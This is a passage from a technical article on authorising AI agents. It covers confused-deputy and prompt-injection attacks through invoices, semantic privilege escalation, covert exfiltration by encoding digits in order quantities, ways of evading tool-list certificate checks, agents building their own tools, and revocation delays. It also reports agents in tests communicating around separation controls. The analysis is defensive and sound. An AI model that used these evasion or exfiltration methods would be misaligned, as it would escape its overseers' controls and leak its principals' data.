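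Linking each call to the user's consent is harder. A user typically approves a set of scopes once, in a browser, and the agent then sends the resulting token with every call. An investigator may be able to show that the user approved "files:write" in the morning, but not that the user wanted a particular file overwritten in the afternoon. A structured request for one action would tie the approval much more closely to what the user wanted. Tigera's *MCP's Auth Hardening*, which examined the release candidate for the July version, likewise concludes that delegation, audit and the authorisation of individual requests remain outside the specification. Tigera sells security software and so has an interest in finding such gaps, but the specification confirms these ones.

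### The confused deputy

An agent with a narrow credential is still open to a confused-deputy attack, in which someone tricks it into misusing its own permissions. Suppose a supplier hides in an invoice an instruction telling the purchasing agent to order a €480 phone for an address in another city. The supplier has no right to spend the company's money, but the agent does, and the order is within its €500 limit. The shop sees a valid credential and an acceptable sum. Narrow scope limits the size of the loss but doesn't prevent it.

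MCP's security guidance describes a form of this attack on servers that connect agents to another company's service. Such a server may use the same identity with that service no matter which agent's software is making the request. When a user first approves access, the service stores a cookie in the user's browser to record the approval. An attacker then registers a program with the MCP server and sends the user a link that starts another login. Because the cookie is already there, the service skips the consent screen, and the attacker receives a code. The attacker can exchange this code for a token and use the service as if they were the user.

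The MCP server can fix this by keeping a list of the programs each user has approved and asking the user before allowing a new one. This works because the server follows a fixed login procedure, to which its developers can add a step. An agent that reads an invoice has no comparable procedure, because data and instructions both reach it as text.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* traces every documented attack on tool use in its collection to agents trusting what tools return, even though an attacker may have written it. One person did all the classifying, so this finding warrants some caution. The survey also cites tests of the programming agents Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Cursor in which 50–80% of attacks succeeded. Newer models may resist attacks better, but a company can't assume they always will when it sets its limits.

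The survey recommends labelling text by its source. A label helps most if ordinary code acts on it. For example, the purchasing system could reject any order whose delivery address came from an invoice. The agent could also use a different credential depending on who is asking, so that a supplier's message could prompt it to correct an invoice but never to buy anything. That requires the agent's software to track where each request came from. *Why MCP security is different* notes that MCP does not by itself show a server which user started a request.

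### Permitted steps with a forbidden result

The main objection to relying on narrow scope is that an agent can combine permitted actions to produce a result that nobody permitted. The agent doesn't need any new credential to do this. The survey of agent threats calls this semantic privilege escalation and defines it as a sequence of individually authorised tool calls whose combined effect exceeds the intended authorisation. Obsidian Security, a security vendor, describes the typical pattern as an agent reading from a restricted source, transforming the material and writing it somewhere with different controls.

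Permission to read invoices and buy goods is enough for the purchasing agent to leak what the company pays its suppliers. The agent could read the invoices, copy the prices into the delivery instructions for a €5 order, and place the order with a supplier the attacker runs. It is allowed to read the invoices, and €5 is far below its spending limit.

The definition depends on what the principal intended, and usually nobody has written that down in full. If the company had a rule that invoice data must not leave the company, its systems could enforce at least part of that rule. How much a company can enforce in practice therefore depends on how much of the intention it can turn into rules.

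A defence could start with rules about whole sequences of tool calls. Otsuka and colleagues describe a policy language called MAPL, which can specify which tools an agent may use, in what order and under which conditions. A checkpoint in front of each tool blocks any call that breaks the policy. The purchasing company could forbid any agent that has read an invoice from sending free text to outsiders. This rule would stop the attack through delivery instructions, and the checkpoint would only have to record whether each agent has read an invoice.

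The same rule would stop the agent from asking a supplier about a mistake on an invoice, which is part of its job. The company would probably make an exception for messages to known suppliers, and an attacker who controls one of those suppliers could use the exception. An agent could also send data out without any free text, for example by ordering four pens, seven folders and two staplers to communicate the digits 4, 7 and 2. Otsuka and colleagues observe more generally that an agent can satisfy every rule about its behaviour while pursuing the wrong objective. Sequence rules are still worthwhile because they block the easy routes and make the remaining ones slow.

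The company could also keep incompatible permissions apart by letting one agent read invoices and another place orders, so that neither could leak the prices alone. Key binding would stop the agents from sharing credentials, but they could still share information. The agents in OpenAI's tests were supposed to work separately, but they exchanged tens of thousands of messages through a package service.

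The company would therefore have to restrict what the two agents can tell each other. It might let the invoice agent report only yes or no on whether an invoice matches an order. Each answer carries at most one bit of information, so the agent would need at least 67 answers to pass on an arbitrary 20-digit number. Separation is probably the strongest of these measures where work divides this cleanly. Many tasks can't be divided this way, and agents are attractive partly because they can combine information from different places.

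Limits on totals help when the harm comes from repetition. If any purchase above €500 needs approval, a compromised agent might buy a €5,000 machine as ten parts costing €500 each. A daily limit of €2,000 would stop it after the fourth part that day. A limit of 20 invoices a day would not prevent a leak, but it would keep the agent from copying the whole archive overnight.

### More requests, more chances for error

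One drawback of narrow scopes is that agents must request credentials more often. To limit these requests, servers following the MCP specification should ask for all the scopes an operation needs together, because asking for them one by one forces repeated rounds of authorisation. If a server's first refusal doesn't specify any scopes, the agent's software requests every scope on the server's published list. That list is supposed to contain only what basic use requires, but if a careless operator lists every scope, agents will request them all.

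Every extra request also gives the issuer another chance to make a mistake. Suppose an issuer wrongly approves one request in a thousand, and its mistakes are independent. If a company gives its agent one credential for €100,000 of purchases, the chance that the approval is a mistake is 0.1%. If it instead requires 200 credentials for €500 each, the chance of at least one mistaken approval is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%.

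For ordinary purchases, the narrow credentials are still better because one mistake can lose only €500, rather than €100,000 with the broad credential. The expected loss is at most €100 either way, since 0.001 × €100,000 equals 200 × 0.001 × €500. The narrow credentials also help if an attacker takes over the agent after a correct approval, because the attacker must go back to the issuer for each further purchase, whereas the broad credential lets them spend whatever remains of the €100,000.

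In practice, narrowing the scope will change the error rate. A request for one payment to one account is easier to judge than a request for "payments", which should reduce mistakes. But if people have to review the requests, approval fatigue will increase mistakes.

The calculation changes when an agent can use one credential to obtain another. In the earlier example, permission to edit suppliers' bank details qualified the agent to approve payments of up to €50,000. The company could split that permission into 200 credentials, one for each supplier. But if the payment issuer accepted any of them as evidence, an agent that requested them all would have an 18% chance of getting at least one by mistake, and could then use it to obtain the payment credential. The loss would no longer be proportional to the scope of the credential that the issuer approved in error. To benefit from the split,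 the company would also have to limit what each credential qualifies the agent for, so that permission to edit one supplier's details could lead, at most, to permission to pay that supplier.

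## What happens to a credential when the agent gains a new tool?

In most current systems, nothing happens to the credential. Suppose a company certifies an agent that can write code and run tests, and the agent later adds a web browser from a plugin marketplace. The credential's claims, signature and expiry date stay the same, so verifiers still accept it. But the issuer assessed an agent that worked only on the company's own code. With a browser, the agent can read text written by an attacker and send the code to any website. The issuer never assessed that combination and might have refused to certify it.

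When an agent gains a new tool, its permissions stay the same while its capabilities grow. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) calls this silent capability escalation. The old credential also becomes weaker evidence for issuing new ones, because an issuer that accepts it is relying on an assessment of a less capable agent.

Zhou wants the credential to stop working as soon as the agent's tools change. A language model receives tool descriptions and user messages alike as text, but outside the model, the tools determine what the agent can do and the conversation influences what it chooses to do. Tools also change rarely enough for somebody to approve each change, whereas the conversation changes with every message. Zhou therefore ties the credential to the tools, not the conversation. Tying it to the agent's program would not be enough, because the program stays the same when the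 agent discovers a new tool through the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

### A certificate for one list of tools

Zhou's capability-bound certificate extends X.509, the certificate format that websites use for encrypted connections. It identifies the agent, the party that certified it, and the agent's public key and language model. It also limits the sensitivity of the credentials the agent may use and contains a hash, or short fingerprint, of the agent's whole tool list.

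Each tool on the list has a name, a version, a hash of its source code and a set of permissions. The issuer puts the list into a standard order and format and applies SHA-256, a function that turns any amount of data into a 256-bit number called a hash. The same list always gives the same hash, but changing a single character gives a different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different lists with the same hash. The issuer then signs the certificate.

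In this example the hashes are invented and shortened:

```
When the issuer signs:
  code_gen     1.4   code 81c0...   write project files
  unit_test    3.2   code f27a...   run project tests
  Hash of the list: 6b1d...

After the agent adds a browser:
  code_gen     1.4   code 81c0...   write project files
  unit_test    3.2   code f27a...   run project tests
  web_browser  2.0   code d95e...   open any website
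  Hash of the list: a402...
```

Suppose the agent now requests the password for the company's code repository. The verifier makes four checks and refuses the request if any of them fails:

1. It checks the chain of certificates from an issuer it trusts down to the agent. Every signature must be genuine, and no certificate may have wider limits than the one above it. For instance, it can't allow a language model that the certificate above it excludes.
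2. It computes the hash of the agent's current tool list and compares it with the hash in the certificate.
3. It compares the sensitivity of the requested password with the limit in the agent's certificate.
4. It checks that nobody has revoked the certificate.

The agent passes all four checks with two tools. With three, it still passes the first because the signatures are still genuine, but it fails the second because a402 does not match 6b1d. The verifier needs no information about what a browser is or whether it is dangerous. To restore access, a person or organisation has to authorise a certificate for all three tools, which gives them a chance to judge the combination. Removing a tool also invalidates the certificate, even if the removal makes the agent safer.

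The verifier in this design controls access to other credentials, so the second check can interrupt escalation. An agent that has changed its tools can't use its certificate to collect the next password. But it can still use any access token it already has to reach a service that doesn't check tool lists.

The second check also misses changes that have been undone. Zhou formally claims that once an agent's tools change, it is refused from then on, but the algorithm compares only the current tool list with the signed one. An agent could add the browser, read a malicious page, remove the browser and then make its request. It would pass all four checks with the attacker's instructions still in its conversation, because the design deliberately ignores the conversation. To prevent this, the software that installs tools would have to report every change so that the issuer could revoke the certificate.

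These certificates are not W3C verifiable credentials (VCs), though an issuer could include the same hash in a VC's claims. *InterSAGE* (2026) instead proposes that each tool's provider issue the agent a separate VC for that tool. The provider first checks that the permissions the tool requires fall within a fixed boundary for the agent. The agent can then add a permitted tool without replacing its main credential. But the check covers one tool at a time, so it would not catch a dangerous combination of tools that are each within the boundary.

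### Tests on the design's own list of attacks

Zhou built a prototype and measured its speed on a laptop. In the basic version, checking a certificate chain took about 97 microseconds, and hashing a list of ten tools took about five more. This version requires the agent to show the verifier its whole tool list, which a company may not want to reveal to its partners. A privacy-preserving version lets the agent prove that its certificate is valid while hiding chosen details, and checking that proof took 13.8 milliseconds. The checks in both versions are short compared with a typical tool call, which Zhou says takes 50 to 500 milliseconds.

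Zhou then ran a research assistant made of five agents 90 times, using real calls to Anthropic's Claude models. The checks and the signed log added about 10 milliseconds to runs of about 60 seconds, which is less than 0.02%. The paper's summary gives this figure for pipelines of 5 to 20 agents, but the tests with more than five agents used simulated tool delays. In those tests, the overhead per agent stayed roughly constant, at 1.3 to 1.5 milliseconds. The total overhead would therefore likely also be tiny with 20 real agents, though Zhou did not measure this.

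The same system detected all seven attacks that Zhou staged against it:

| Attack | What exposed it |
|---|---|
| Adding a tool | The tool was not on the signed list |
| Replacing a tool's code | The hash of the list changed |
| Using a different language model | The certificate specified another model |
| Passing on permissions without a valid certificate | The chain check failed |
| Delegating through too many agents | The chain exceeded its depth limit |
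| Altering the log | The log's hashes no longer matched |
| Replacing an agent's output | Running the model again gave a different answer |

Only the first two attacks change the tool list. The system raised no false alarms in the 90 normal runs, which contained 630 tool calls. With so few runs, Zhou can say only that the true false-alarm rate is probably below 3.3%.

All seven attacks went undetected under the three alternatives, which were no protection, OAuth, and OpenTelemetry (a widely used system for recording what software does). This is weak evidence for the new design, because Zhou chose attacks that match the requirements the design was built to meet. OAuth, for example, was never designed to detect that an agent has installed a browser. Zhou, who works for the company Genupixel Technology, published the work as a preprint in March 2026, and no independent test of the design appears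 to have followed. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, criticise relying on a tool list, but on theoretical grounds and without running the system.

### Who measures the tool list?

The verifier can hash only the list it receives, so an attacker who controls the agent or the machine it runs on can submit the old two-tool list and keep using the browser. The privacy-preserving version is even more vulnerable, because the agent computes the hash itself and the verifier may never see the list. Zhou's proof that different lists have different hashes does not establish that the agent submitted the true list.

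A company can avoid relying on the agent's report by sending every tool call through a proxy, a separate program on a machine that the agent can't alter. Zhou built a small proxy of this kind for MCP tools. A proxy can identify which tools the agent calls through it, but it can't detect a browser running on the agent's own machine, so the company would also have to block every other route from that machine to the network.

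*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a comparable design that checks an agent's model, tools and standing instructions just before each run. Its checks run in the same process as the rest of the simulated system, and nothing measures the host machine. According to the paper, a full system would measure the host and let an outside party check the result.

Hardware attestation provides a measurement without relying on the agent's honesty. It uses a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a computer where the processor isolates a program from everything else, including the operating system. As *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains, the hardware measures the software loaded at launch and signs the result. The signing key ultimately depends on the processor's manufacturer. A verifier elsewhere checks the signature and compares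 the measurement with that of the approved software.

If an attacker has replaced the agent's program before launch, the measurement changes and the verifier can refuse the agent. An ordinary credential can't reveal the replacement. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) points out that an agent can present a valid decentralized identifier (DID) while running a compromised model on a tampered machine. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) adds that the verifier has to trust the manufacturer and needs up-to-date reference values. Without up-to-date values, the verifier might reject a legitimate update or accept an old program with a known flaw.

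But a measurement at launch doesn't cover tools the agent adds later. Zhou notes that an agent whose program has passed hardware attestation can still acquire tools without anyone noticing. A company could combine the two methods by putting the component that loads tools inside the TEE. The hardware would confirm that this component was the approved one, and the component would report the current tool list. This works only if the agent can't use a tool without going through the component.

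Like a valid signature, attestation can't show whose instructions an agent is now following, because a malicious web page can redirect the agent without changing its program. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) therefore proposes attesting the agent's observed actions by checking them against limits derived from its authorised job. This could reveal that a coding agent has started reading payroll files, if the limits for its job exclude them.

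The hardware has weaknesses. SecurityWeek reports that researchers at Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology extracted keys from Intel and AMD systems by placing a device between the processor and the memory. Someone with a stolen attestation key can sign a report for approved software while running something else. *πCreds* (2026) notes that such key theft "completely invalidates attestation guarantees", and that manufacturers don't claim to protect against physical attacks.

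Such an attack requires physical access to the machine, so it matters most when the verifier distrusts the machine's owner. A company that runs its agents in its own guarded building has less to fear from it than a bank that receives requests from a stranger's agent. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes waiting for robust hardware fixes as unrealistic as of 2026. Some other attacks don't need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) demonstrates a software-only attack that extracted a root secret from one generation of AMD server processors. Attestation is still useful against an attacker who has compromised only the agent, because that attacker would first have to defeat the hardware's protection.

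### Tools with hidden code

Zhou's list includes a hash of a tool's source code if that code is public. For a closed tool, it includes only a hash of the public description, which consists of the name, the version and the format of requests and replies. The provider can change the code without changing the description. For example, if a translation service started keeping a copy of every document it received, its description could stay the same, and the agent's certificate would then remain valid.

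A hash proves little about a tool that runs on someone else's server, even if the source code is public, because the agent's owner can hash the published code but can't see whether the server runs it. Zhang and Zhang give the example of a wrapper, a small local program that passes requests on, which begins to call a different remote service while its own code and hash stay the same. The provider could use hardware attestation to prove which program its server runs, but then verifiers would have to check every provider as well as every agent.

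Zhou suggests catching hidden changes afterwards by running the agent's model again on the recorded input and comparing the answers. This can't expose the translation service, because a tool that secretly keeps a copy can return the same translation as before. The comparison is also unreliable for models whose answers vary a lot, because a different answer is then weak evidence that anything is wrong. When Zhou gave nine models the same prompts repeatedly, the average share of matching characters between a model's answers ranged from 98.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 16.9% for Kimi K2.5.

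Some tools come with written instructions for the language model, and these can do harm even if the code is harmless. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions of an email tool that have the same request format and the same code, which sends whatever text the agent provides. One version's instructions tell the agent to fill in a fixed template, while the other's tell it to copy a password into the message. The paper proves that if a reviewer's evidence is identical for a safe tool and a leaking one, no sound rule based on that evidence can exempt either from further checks.

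Hashing the instructions along with the code would detect later changes to the instructions. It wouldn't help if a reviewer failed to recognise harmful instructions, since the issuer would then sign a hash of the harmful version.

Li and colleagues therefore check each tool call immediately before it takes effect, when the recipient and text of the message are known. Their system, PACE, compares the proposed action with permissions derived from the user's authenticated request. They tested it on eight benchmarks with three model families. Across 79 comparisons, PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 and tied for the lowest in 14. It reduced the agents' success at ordinary tasks by at most three percentage points. However, the full security proof does not cover the configuration they tested, which was more permissive because it could restore some calls that one of the checks had blocked.

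### How often updates would require approval

Zhou estimates that an agent with ten tools, each updated weekly, would need about 520 new signatures a year. Zhou calls this burden negligible because each signature takes less than 100 microseconds. That is true of the computing time, but the design is supposed to require a person or organisation to explicitly authorise any change to the tools. If somebody reviewed every update, one agent would need about two reviews per working day.

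A company with many agents could review each update once for all the agents that use the tool. If they all use the same ten tools, it would still need only two reviews a day. That is manageable if the reviewer only has to confirm where the update came from, but reading the changed code properly could take hours. If the review is delayed, the agents either stop working or continue with an old version that may have a known security flaw.

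To reduce the work, Zhou proposes automatic renewal and approval for a range of versions, such as any release of a search tool from 2.0 up to, but not including, 3.0. Both remove some of the protection. If an attacker takes over the search tool's publisher and releases a malicious version 2.1, the agent will accept it without another review. A company could reasonably automate updates that come from the same publisher and request no new permissions, and have a person review every tool that is new to the agent. This would catch the browser in the opening example, but not the malicious version 2.1.

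### Agents that write their own tools

An agent that can run code may not need to install a browser, because a few lines of code can download a web page or send a file to another computer. The agent in the opening example already has a tool for writing code and another for running tests, and a test is a program. If the test tool has internet access, the agent can write a simple browser and run it as a test without changing its tool list or the hash.

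Zhou acknowledges that the certificate can record that an agent can execute code, but that nobody can predict from this record what the code will do. A tool list for the agents that attacked Hugging Face would have had a single entry for running commands, whether they ran them to read a log file or to take over a cluster.

A company can limit such an agent by running its code in a sandbox, an enclosed environment without access to the network or other files. The sandbox must enforce the restriction itself, since an entry on a signed list can't stop a program from connecting to a website. Any exception to the sandbox can become a way out, as OpenAI's package service did.

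*Agent libOS* (2026) describes a more detailed version of this approach. An agent can write a new tool while it works, but the tool's code has no direct access to files, the network or other programs. The code must request each operation from the surrounding system, which checks the request against the permissions the agent already has. A browser written by the agent would therefore fail unless the agent was already allowed to use the network. This makes it less important to notice every new tool, because creating one doesn't give the agent permission to use any new resources.

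### Changes that leave the tool list untouched

Zhang and Zhang argue that an unchanged tool list is "neither sufficient nor necessary" for an old permission to remain appropriate, because many updates are harmless and the risk can grow even when the tools stay the same. Their clearest example is a coding agent that finishes testing and starts publishing its changes to a shared repository. It uses the same model and tools, but a mistake now affects other people.

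They list six kinds of change that should prompt a review of a permission: new tools, a change to the model or its standing instructions, delegation to another agent, a new phase of the task, untrusted text entering the agent's lasting memory, and a weakening of the safeguards around the agent. Zhou's certificate directly covers the tools and the model and limits delegation, but it deliberately excludes memory.

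Zhang and Zhang would have the user set two limits at the start, instead of requiring approval for every change. The first specifies the kinds of change after which the permission stays valid. Any other change suspends it, even if the agent's next action would be harmless. The second is a ceiling on what the agent may do, which nothing during the task can raise. At any moment, the agent receives only the proposed permissions that fall within this ceiling.

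For the coding agent, the user could set a ceiling that allows editing and testing but not publishing. The user could also keep the permission valid when existing tools are updated, but not when a tool that uses the network is added. Adding the browser would then suspend the permission. If the agent wrote its own browser instead, the system might not detect the change, but it would still block any attempt to use the network because the ceiling doesn't allow network access.

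The ceiling limits the agent's actions whether or not anyone detects a new tool, so it works more like Parkinson and colleagues' envelope than like a certificate. Zhang and Zhang prove that the ceiling holds if a monitor outside the agent's control observes all relevant actions and never underestimates their effects. Both conditions are hard to meet. For example, a monitor that treats a test run as harmless will miss a network connection made during the test. Zhang and Zhang have not measured how often their rules would stop an attack or interrupt legitimate work.

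## Do short lifetimes and revocation stop the escalation?

A token that expires after 15 minutes limits harm even if monitoring fails to detect that an agent is compromised. Expiry works well against a thief who has only a copy of the token. It helps much less against an attacker who controls the agent, because the agent can renew its token and obtain more powerful credentials before the first one expires.

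### Lifetime, renewal and revocation delay

Three durations determine how long an attacker keeps access. The lifetime is how long one credential works. The renewal period is how long the agent can keep replacing that credential without new approval. The revocation delay is the time from the decision to cancel a credential until every verifier refuses it.

Suppose an attacker takes over the purchasing agent at 10:00, just after it receives a 15-minute bearer token that proves its membership of the firm. A separate thief copies the token but can't use the agent. Eight seconds later, as in the earlier example, the agent has a 24-hour credential for approving large payments. The company's security staff notice the problem at noon and tell the issuer to stop renewing the membership token.

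| Who has access | If the issuer only refuses renewal | If it also revokes the membership token, with a 30-second delay |
|---|---|---|
| Thief with a copy of the first token | Until 10:15 | Until 10:15 |
| Attacker using the agent's membership token | Until 12:15 at the latest | Until 30 seconds after noon |
| Attacker using the payment credential | Until 10:00 the next day | Until 10:00 the next day |

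The thief's copy stops working when it expires or when revocation takes effect, whichever comes first. An attacker who controls the agent has the two hours it took the staff to notice, plus at most 15 minutes from the token's lifetime. Neither response affects the payment credential, which somebody has to revoke separately.

A limit on renewals can end an agent's access even if nobody has noticed the attack. *AI Agent Identity Is Being Solved Backwards* (Artis, 2026), an article for the industry body Cloud Security Alliance, describes a design in which tokens last five minutes by default. An agent can renew its token for the same or a narrower scope, but only a limited number of times, and the system logs each renewal. With a limit of 11 renewals, for example, the agent would have to make a new request after an hour. The limit helps only if the issuer examines new requests more carefully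 than renewals. If the same automatic rule approves both, the attacker can get a new token and continue.

### How much validity goes unused

Artis supports short lifetimes with a calculation about 100 agents that complete two-minute tasks with 15-minute tokens. Each token stays valid for 13 minutes after its task ends. Artis assumes that each agent completes 1,000 tasks a day and arrives at 21,666 "agent-hours" of needless validity a day. But 1,000 two-minute tasks take 2,000 minutes, and a day has only 1,440, so an agent can't complete that many one after another. The unit is also wrong, since 100 agents have only 2,400 agent-hours in a day. The total is in token-hours, because each agent has several live tokens at once.

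With a feasible 700 tasks per agent, the result is:

100 agents × 700 tasks × 13 minutes = 910,000 minutes, or about 15,167 token-hours a day

On average, about 632 valid tokens are unneeded at any moment. Cutting the lifetime to five minutes would reduce the unneeded valid time to 3,500 token-hours. Ending each token when its task finishes would eliminate it, leaving only the 2,333 token-hours in which the agents are working.

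Making a token expire when its task ends is harder than giving it a short lifetime, because the issuer doesn't know in advance exactly how long the task will take. The agent's software can report that the task is over, but the cancellation then has to reach the services. For these 100 agents, that would mean 70,000 cancellations a day. A company could instead issue two-minute tokens and renew them for tasks that take longer.

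Token-hours measure the opportunity to use a stolen token, not the expected harm. An hour of access to a public price list matters less than a second of access to the payment system. Key binding also removes much of the risk from copied tokens, whatever their lifetime.

Agent protocols don't reliably impose even these limits. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025) describes bearer tokens that sometimes remain valid for hours, and guidelines that recommend short lifetimes but leave enforcement optional. It warns that a thief who intercepted a travel agent's token on public Wi-Fi could still alter flights days later if nothing had cancelled the token. Otsuka and colleagues also list token lifetime among the gaps in Agent2Agent (A2A).

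### Fifteen minutes is a long time for an agent

The purchasing agent needs eight seconds to reach the payment credential, so it could complete the escalation more than 100 times before a 15-minute token expires. A two-minute lifetime would not prevent the escalation either. To do that, the buying credential would have to expire within about four seconds of issue, before the agent uses it as evidence for the payment credential, and even then the agent could request it again.

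*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) gives limits on how many operations an agent can perform after an issuer decides to revoke its token. For an agent that performs v operations a second, the maximum is v × L if the token stays valid until its lifetime of L seconds ends. If the issuer sends the revocation to every service at once, the maximum is v × d, where d is the network delay. Both limits grow with the agent's speed, so the paper also considers tokens that work for a fixed number of operations, n, after which the agent has to return to the issuer. A faster agent reaches n sooner but can't exceed it.

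| Method | Most operations after revocation | At 1 operation a second | At 10 operations a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for a 15-minute token to expire | v × L | 900 | 9,000 |
| Notify services within 30 seconds | v × d | 30 | 300 |
| Limit each token to 50 operations | n | 50 | 50 |

Limiting the number of operations per token is therefore the best protection against a fast agent that does harm through repetition. Somebody other than the agent has to keep the count, and because each token has its own limit, 700 agents with 50 operations each could still perform 35,000. The limit also wouldn't stop the purchasing agent, which needs only four successful requests to reach the payment credential.

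### Revoking a verifiable credential

A verifier that checks a VC offline may not learn that the issuer has revoked it. The W3C's *Bitstring Status List v1.0* (Longley, Sporny and Steele, 2025) specifies a status list to address this. The issuer publishes a long row of bits, and each credential contains the list's web address and the credential's position in the row. In one of the standard's examples, an employee's credential has position 94567 in list 3. The verifier downloads the list, checks its signature and reads the bit at that position. A 1 means the issuer has revoked the credential, and a 0 means it has not.

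An issuer can also use a list to suspend credentials. Unlike revocation, suspension is reversible, so it suits agents well. A monitoring system could automatically suspend the credential of an agent that behaves oddly, and staff could restore it after a false alarm.

The lists are designed to protect holders' privacy. If every credential had its own status page, the issuer could see when and where its holder used it. A shared list has at least 131,072 positions, so a request for it reveals little about which credential the verifier is checking, as long as the issuer has signed enough credentials to fill much of the list. A list of the minimum size is 16 kilobytes and usually compresses to a few hundred bytes because most of its bits are zeros.

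Longley and colleagues recommend that verifiers cache the list, keeping a copy for later checks. This improves privacy and lets verifiers continue during an outage, but it delays revocation. If an issuer takes up to five minutes to publish a new list and verifiers keep each copy for 15 minutes, a revoked credential can work for up to 20 more minutes. Even with that delay, revocation greatly shortens the life of a credential valid for a year, but it achieves nothing for a 15-minute credential, which will expire first. The 100 agents in the earlier calculation would also use up a list of the minimum size in less than two days if each of their tokens were a VC with its own position.

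The standard also lets the holder supply the list with the credential, so that the verifier doesn't have to contact anyone. A compromised agent would supply an old list from before its revocation. The issuer's signature on that list is genuine, so the verifier will accept it until the list expires, unless it requires a more recent one. For powerful credentials, the verifier should download the list itself. If the download fails, it must either refuse an agent that may be honest or risk accepting a revoked one.

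### Revoking an access token

A service that receives an access token can check with the issuer's server whether the token is still active, which OAuth calls introspection. If the service checks before every operation, revocation takes effect almost immediately. But these checks reveal every use of the token to the issuer, each operation has to wait for a response, and an outage at the issuer can stop work at every service that relies on them.

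The other common approach is to let services check signed tokens offline. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) concludes that revocation is then "extremely hard or even impossible". As a compromise, it suggests tokens that expire after about five minutes, so the issuer can revoke an agent's access by refusing to refresh its token. Services don't have to check each operation with the issuer, but honest agents lose access if the issuer is unavailable for more than five minutes.

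Security signals avoid much of this waiting. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework lets one organisation send others signed notices of events such as the end of a login session. A service can keep checking tokens offline and consult only the notices it has received. But the sender has to know which services need a notice, and a service that misses one will keep accepting the token.

| Method | What the issuer learns about use | If the issuer is unreachable | Delay before revocation takes effect |
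|---|---|---|---|
| Cached status list | Little, if many credentials share the list | Checks continue until the list expires | Publication time plus caching time |
| Status list supplied by the agent | Almost nothing | Checks continue until the list expires | Up to the remaining validity of the list |
| Introspection before every operation | When and where the agent uses the token | Services have to refuse the token or take a risk | Almost none |
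| Security signals | Little about individual uses | Tokens still work, but notices may not arrive | Usually seconds, if delivery works |
| Short lifetime and refused renewal | When the agent renews | Agents lose access as their tokens expire | Up to one token lifetime |

A company can combine these methods according to the harm each action could do. A supplier could check an agent's membership against a cached list before showing it prices, while a bank could check with the issuer before every payment. Checking with the issuer probably delays the payment by a fraction of a second, which hardly matters for a transfer that may be irreversible.

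A revocation is also incomplete while other services still accept the token, even if a server has acknowledged the request. The title of *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (2026) makes this point about the gateways through which agents reach their tools. Artis promises revocation in under 30 seconds for a token, an agent, a task or a whole delegation chain, but his article includes no test of that figure, and he is promoting his own design.

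### Credentials obtained with a revoked credential

Revoking the membership token, even immediately, would leave the payment credential valid. The bank would check the payment credential's signature, expiry date and status, and find nothing wrong. To undo the escalation, the company must also cancel the credentials the agent obtained with its membership token, and then any it obtained with those.

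This requires the issuers to record which credentials the agent presented as evidence for each request. For the purchasing agent, with the labels from the earlier example, the record might look like this:

| Credential | Issued | Expires | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| c1, buying goods | 10:00:02 | 10:15:02 | c0 |
| c2, reading invoices | 10:00:04 | 10:15:04 | c0, c1 |
| c3, changing bank details | 10:00:06 | 10:15:06 | c2 |
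| c4, approving payments | 10:00:08 | 10:00:08 the next day | c1, c3 |

The staff start with every version of c0 that the agent has held since 10:00 and follow the evidence to c4. They are applying the growth rule to what the agent actually obtained, which a computer can do almost instantly.

By noon, however, c1, c2 and c3 have expired. If the issuers delete expired credentials from their records, nothing connects c0 with c4, and c4 stays valid until the next morning. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) cites earlier work which found that correct revocation needs a history of authorisations as well as the permissions agents can reach now. Issuers should therefore keep each record at least until everything that depends on it has expired.

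Automatic cancellation can also go too far. *VERA* (2026) considers an agent that receives its authority from both a scheduling agent and a billing agent. If the company removes the scheduling agent's grant, the authority from the billing agent may still be valid. The record therefore has to show whether a credential needed all of its evidence or part would have been enough. After a compromise, a cautious company would cancel everything and reissue what the honest agents still need, but doing this after a routine change, such as an agent's move to another department, would cause a lot of unnecessary disruption.

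The record is harder to build when several organisations issue the credentials, because the first issuer may not know who later relied on its signature. Status lists partly solve this. The issuer of c4 can note the list positions of c1 and c3 and keep checking them after signing c4. Longley and colleagues treat such continued monitoring as a possible threat to holders' privacy, but here it lets an issuer find out that a credential it relied on has been revoked.

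The delays add up, though. Suppose each issuer takes up to 20 minutes to notice a revocation, and the buying, invoice and bank-detail credentials are also VCs that last all day. After c0 is revoked, it may take 20 minutes for the issuer of c1 to cancel it, 40 minutes for the issuer of c4 to respond, and an hour for the bank to refuse c4. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* finds that the delay also grows with depth in a tree of delegated tokens.

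*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* describes another design, Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials, in which child agents' credentials stop working unless their parent periodically proves that it is still live. This limits the "zombie window", the time a child can keep operating after its parent is revoked. But if the network drops a few of these proofs, honest agents stop working too.

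An agent may have used a token to start a long-running job or, as at OpenAI, to create an account, and revoking the token doesn't necessarily stop the job or close the account. Responders therefore need a record of what the agent created, as well as the credentials it received. A record of issued credentials also won't include passwords and keys that the agent found in files.

### When an attacker controls the place that issues tokens

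Short lifetimes are weakest when an attacker can make new tokens at will. A compromise of TanStack, a collection of open-source packages for building websites, showed this in May 2026, after the project had already replaced long-lived publishing tokens with short-lived ones. The case is useful evidence even though published accounts attribute the attack to a criminal group rather than to AI agents, and the credentials were access tokens, not VCs.

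TanStack distributes its packages through npm, the main registry for JavaScript software. npm recommends a feature called trusted publishing as a way to eliminate long-lived tokens. A project names the automated process that is allowed to publish its packages. When that process runs, the build system confirms the process's identity to npm and npm accepts the release, so nobody has to store a password or a permanent token.

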